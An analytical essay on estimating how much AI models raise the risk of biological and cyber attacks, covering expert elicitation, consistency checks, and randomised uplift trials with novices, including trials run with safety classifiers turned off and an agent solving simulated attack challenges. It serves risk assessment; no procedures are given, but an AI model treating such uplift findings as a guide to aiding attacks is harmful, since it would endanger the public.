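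Asking experts to write down their reasons helps a little. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* strongly recommends it because written reasons make biases easier to spot and outliers easier to interpret. For the attributable share, an organiser can ask for something more specific, such as three attacks that would have failed without AI and the step at which each would have failed, since an expert who cannot describe even one has probably guessed the share.

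### How much to ask at once

In an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models, a commenter proposed dropping most of the structure. SaferAI could describe a real, not yet widely released model in detail and ask experts for the median yearly risk, instead of asking about single attack steps and an imaginary AI that can solve certain test problems. The commenter's main reason was that the step-by-step models leave out considerations that could change the answer enormously. For instance, many more attackers may take up a type of crime once it becomes profitable, and defenders may spend more once their losses grow. Experts who estimate the overall risk can allow for such reactions.

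Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts had told the team that narrower questions were easier to reason about. He cited an elicitation textbook that refers to three older studies in which splitting a quantity into parts improved the estimates, but admitted that multiplying the parts together might undo the improvement. A detailed model also shows which steps drive the risk and where experts disagree. Experts often interpret questions differently even on narrow steps, and he worried that each would imagine a different scenario if asked a broad one.

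The commenter was not persuaded by the argument that narrow questions make consensus easier. He or she argued that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the organisers' chosen model hides that disagreement. Kryś answered that the experts might be picturing different scenarios. He hoped to use both approaches in future and check the detailed estimates against the broad ones, but said that time and the cost of paying specialists had prevented it. Putting one attack scenario to human experts costs SaferAI about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

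The commenter has the stronger case on total risk, because estimating individual steps carefully can't make up for leaving out how defenders would react. But the proposed question yields p1, not the change. To get uplift, SaferAI would have to ask a second broad question about a world without the model, and subtracting one very uncertain total from the other would bring back the errors in both. Asking experts what share of the total is attributable to the model would keep the broad view and avoid that subtraction.

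### Checking three answers against each other

Since each form of question fails in its own way, an analyst can ask for p0, p1 and the attributable share and see whether they fit. For an expert who has answered 8% and 10%, the possible shares have these meanings:

| Attributable share | Attempts that succeed only with AI, per 100 | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 1 | Impossible, because successes rise by 2 |
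| 20 in 100 | 2 | AI never hinders |
| 30 in 100 | 3 | AI hinders 1 attempt in 100 |
| 50 in 100 | 5 | AI hinders 3 attempts in 100 |

A share below 20 contradicts the two probabilities. A higher share is possible, but only if the expert believes in the hindrance it implies, and many experts will not have thought about that.

The expert should settle the conflict, not the analyst, because the right correction depends on where the numbers came from. An expert who took the 8% from good records and thought hard about the 10% share may decide that p1 was the guess, and lower it from 10% to 8.9%. Another may realise that the share left out people who would never have tried without AI, and raise it to 20%. Averaging the implied values of R, 1.11 and 1.25, would give an answer that neither expert believes.

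The analyst should keep the first answers as well as the corrected ones. If most of the experts on a panel contradicted themselves at first, those contradictions are better evidence of how precise their estimates are than the corrected answers. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that when risk models built on different assumptions give different results, the differences show which assumptions matter most.

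Agreement among the three numbers is weaker evidence, because an expert can calculate one from the other two. Researchers should therefore ask the share question first, before the expert has seen any baseline, and ask for the two probabilities on a later day.

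## Checking forecast uplift against measured uplift

An expert's answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Forecasters usually check their accuracy by waiting to see what happens, but this doesn't work for the uplift of a rare harm.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of harm uplift

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. An uplift estimate uses two probabilities, one for a world with the AI model and one for a world without it, but only one of these worlds ever exists. If the company in the power-grid example releases its model, we can observe whether attackers shut down a grid in the following years, but not what they would have done without the release. The baseline p0 therefore can't be scored, and neither can D and R.

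Scoring p1 alone is hardly easier when the harm is rare. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an attack at 0.36% a year, another puts it at 0.30%, and the first is right. Each year without an attack favours the wrong expert, though only by a factor of 1.0006. On average, it would take about 53,000 years of records to favour the right expert by 20 to 1. Common crimes such as phishing happen far more often, but they too can be observed only in the world with AI.

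A randomised trial can measure uplift by giving AI to one group and not to another. It can't show how a particular person would have done in the other group, but large random groups are alike on average, so the group without AI shows roughly how the AI group would have done without it. For ethical reasons, researchers can only run such trials on tasks that stop well short of an attack. They can use the results to check forecasts of how much AI helps people with a task, which is only one factor in whether harm occurs.

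### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Three core tasks represented the path to making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no protocols. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

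Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). D is therefore −1.4 percentage points and R is 0.79. By the variance formula for independent errors, the standard error of D is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 3.8 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from −8.8 to +6.1 points for the true difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for R. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised R to 1.18, turning the apparent harm into an apparent benefit.

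Small gaps are therefore hard to measure, just as they are hard to estimate by subtraction. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they had assumed. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 6,000 in each to detect an R of 1.2.

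The separate tasks give more information, because more people completed some of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.89 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
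| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.4 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of people with AI kept cells alive, against 63% of those without it. People with AI also managed that task about six days sooner on average.

The table shows that multiplying success rates across the steps of an attack can give a wrong estimate even when the rates are measured. The product of the three core rates is 1.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, an R of 1.7. The rates Hong and colleagues observed for completing all three tasks were several times higher, and R was below 1. One reason is that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others. Another is that participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce a virus, so the virus rates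 already include success at the cell task. Among people who passed the cell task, the virus rates were about 22% without AI and 26% with it, an R of 1.2 instead of 1.5.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all five tasks. It estimates R at 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical task of this sort (0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Both analyses are compatible with a modest benefit and provide evidence against a large one.

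### What 77 people predicted

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three core tasks. The table gives the medians, with D and R calculated from them:

| | Without AI | With AI | D, in percentage points | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
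| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Both groups of experts together | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Virologists alone | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The superforecasters were closest on both success rates and on D. The virologists were closest on R, although their forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate. The superforecasters and the combined experts had the same R, but the experts' error in D was more than twice as large. Which group understands uplift best therefore depends on whether uplift is measured by D or R.

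Whether the trial contradicts the forecasts also depends on the scale. Every group's D lies above the trial's 95% interval for D, though the superforecasters' is only just above it, while every group's R lies inside the interval for R. If the pooled estimate of 1.32 is right, the virologists' R was almost exactly right.

I would not hire a panel on the strength of this ranking.

The groups were small, and none of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between them was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the groups ranked in the same order by success rate in just over three quarters of the draws. The figures are also medians, so a group's D or R here may not match that of its typical member.

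### Whether the errors cancelled

Each group put both success rates too high, so some of its error should disappear in the comparison. Taking the trial result at face value, the errors were:

| | Without AI | With AI | Left after subtracting | Left after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 5.4 points, or 1.8 times | 21.8 points, or 5.2 times | 16.4 points | 2.8 times |
| Superforecasters | 1.4 points, or 1.2 times | 10.8 points, or 3.1 times | 9.4 points | 2.5 times |
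| Virologists | 23.4 points, or 4.6 times | 34.8 points, or 7.7 times | 11.4 points | 1.7 times |

Most of the virologists' error cancelled in the subtraction, apparently because they had misjudged how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, which affects both estimates. Little of the superforecasters' error cancelled, because they were nearly right about the baseline. Almost all their remaining error was about how much AI would help.

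A measured baseline would have reduced the forecast error. Multiplying the measured 6.6% by the full panel's ratio of 2.25 gives a forecast of 15% for the AI group, instead of 27%. This supports combining experts' ratios with recorded baselines, but 15% is still nearly three times the observed rate.

More forecasters would probably not have removed the remaining error, because all the groups erred in the same direction. Hong and colleagues cite other research in which forecasters, on average, overestimated effects in social science experiments. One trial with nine successes can't establish how large that bias is in forecasts about AI.

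### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked about harm, defined as a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, now knowing the trial results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

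The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift on the task therefore corresponded to a forecast risk about 2.3 times as high, and a D of 20 percentage points on the task corresponded to a D of 0.4 points in the forecast risk.

There is a simple way to get a smaller ratio for the harm. The outbreak question covers accidents as well as attacks, and trained people could cause either. If novices account for a share w of the baseline risk, and only their part rises fivefold, then

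R for the harm = (1 − w) + 5w = 1 + 4w

An R of 2.3 implies that w is about a third. Nobody asked the forecasters for this share, so the calculation shows only that their answers could be coherent. They may also have taken a fivefold result as evidence that AI was advancing quickly in general.

The 0.7% is odd given the panel's first answers. The median forecaster then expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, slightly more than in the hypothetical repeat, yet the median outbreak forecast was only 0.3%. The medians may come from different people, and by the second survey a 25% success rate would have meant rapid progress since 2025. People may also react more strongly to a result when they read it in a question than when they only expect it.

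### The forecast of 1.5% and the later 0.3%

The earlier biorisk survey allows a rough check of that suspicion. Its median expert put the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. After OpenAI's o3 matched one, the later panel put the risk at 0.3%. Taken literally, the estimate made before AI had this capability was five times the estimate made afterward.

Differences in wording don't explain the drop. Both questions concern 2028, and the later one also counts outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage but fewer deaths, which should raise its answer, if anything.

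The mix of respondents explains only part of the difference between 1.5% and 0.3%. The 1.5% comes from experts, while the 0.3% comes from a later panel of 47 experts and 30 superforecasters. But three quarters of that panel answered 1% or less, so only about 19 of the 77 could have answered more than 1%. Even if all 19 were experts, they would be a minority of the 47, so the experts' median was at most 1%. The two surveys did not necessarily have the same experts, and the few who accepted the first survey's long task may have been unusually worried.

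Safeguards could account for more of the difference. In the earlier survey, protections on AI models and DNA orders together reduced one forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes filters that developers had recently built against chemical and biological misuse (METR, 2026). A later forecaster who counted on such filters could give a low number without disagreeing with the 1.5% forecast, which did not specify them.

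The comparison therefore gives reason to suspect that experts overstated the effect of the capability, but it doesn't measure by how much. A fair test would ask the original experts again, now that the old scenario has come true, and would specify the safeguards.

Forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction. Most people in the earlier survey expected AI to take longer to match the virologists than it did, while the later panel overestimated how much AI would help novices. A forecast of harm depends on both estimates, so the two errors can offset each other, and the forecast may look reasonable even though both estimates are wrong.

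### Cyber trials and the age of the results

RAND ran a comparable trial in cybersecurity for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

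On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. If each skill level had about 40 people with AI and 40 without, and about half succeeded, the 95% margin would be 22 points either way, so even an 18-point gap could be due to chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so we can't learn much about uplift from those.

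These results were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that needed no knowledge of hacking. The human participants had had eight hours. This was not a randomised trial, but a control group adds little when people almost always fail without AI and an agent almost always succeeds. On the harder challenges, D would be close to 100 points for any novice able to install the software.

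The laboratory results may also be going out of date. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came before any difficult handwork. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give.

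After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' panel expected little change, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the new analysis is right about the cause of the failures, these forecasts could be too low by as much as the first ones were too high.

A small trial from November 2026 used newer models but a different baseline. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's own model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Mean scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not significant and was due in large part to one outlier. The comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam would add to what attackers already have. Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial had no internet-only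 group to measure that against, so the conclusion has to rest on how poor the plans were.

Trials are generally slow. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR, and preparing it had taken four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat for every model.

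### What a task trial leaves out

Measured uplift depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying rates at about 17% with AI and 5% without, a gap of 12 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the Active Site trial and suggests that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. An analyst who used 4.16 in a risk model as the uplift for making a virus would be assuming that AI helps equally with both.

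Some trials measure plans, so their results are still partly expert forecasts. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Specialists who didn't know which plans had involved AI estimated each plan's chance of success. A specialist who is too generous to every plan raises both groups' scores, so blind marking removes much of that error from the difference between them, but it can't show whether any plan would work.

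Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and their uplift was no longer material in a retest after the developers added safeguards. On a probability scale, a tenth is 10 percentage points, so a model that quadrupled the chance of success from 2% to 8% would not meet the threshold.

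Even a trial of real work measures only one term of the risk equation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It does not measure intent, because the organisers recruit and pay everyone who takes part. Aguirre and colleagues found the largest gains for novices in the first questions of each attack, and suggest that AI may have given people the motivation to continue as well as basic skills. That finding does not show whether AI would also persuade someone to start a crime.

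Persistence matters because a trial has a deadline and an attacker may not. In an invented example, AI halves the average time a determined person needs to succeed, from 12 months to 6, and the chance of success in any month stays constant:

| Time allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | D, in percentage points | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 15% | 28% | 13 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 63% | 86% | 23 | 1.4 |
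| 36 months | 95% | 99.8% | 5 | 1.05 |

The same model gives a large or a negligible uplift depending on when the organisers stop measuring. Practice with AI could instead increase uplift over time. METR notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and 40% of the Active Site group with AI never uploaded an image to the models.

Trials measure how many participants succeed, not how many attacks each person could make. One person with an agent that costs a few dollars per attempt can try hundreds of targets, which raises the expected harm even if the chance of success per target stays the same. In biology, the obstacles to scale include getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and Active Site provided both.

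The systems in the RAND challenges also had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include them, because AI may also be helping the people who protect networks. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's chance of breaking into an undefended system from 10% to 20%, but defenders with AI stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded. The trial would measure an R of 2, even though the share of real attacks that succeed would still be 10%.
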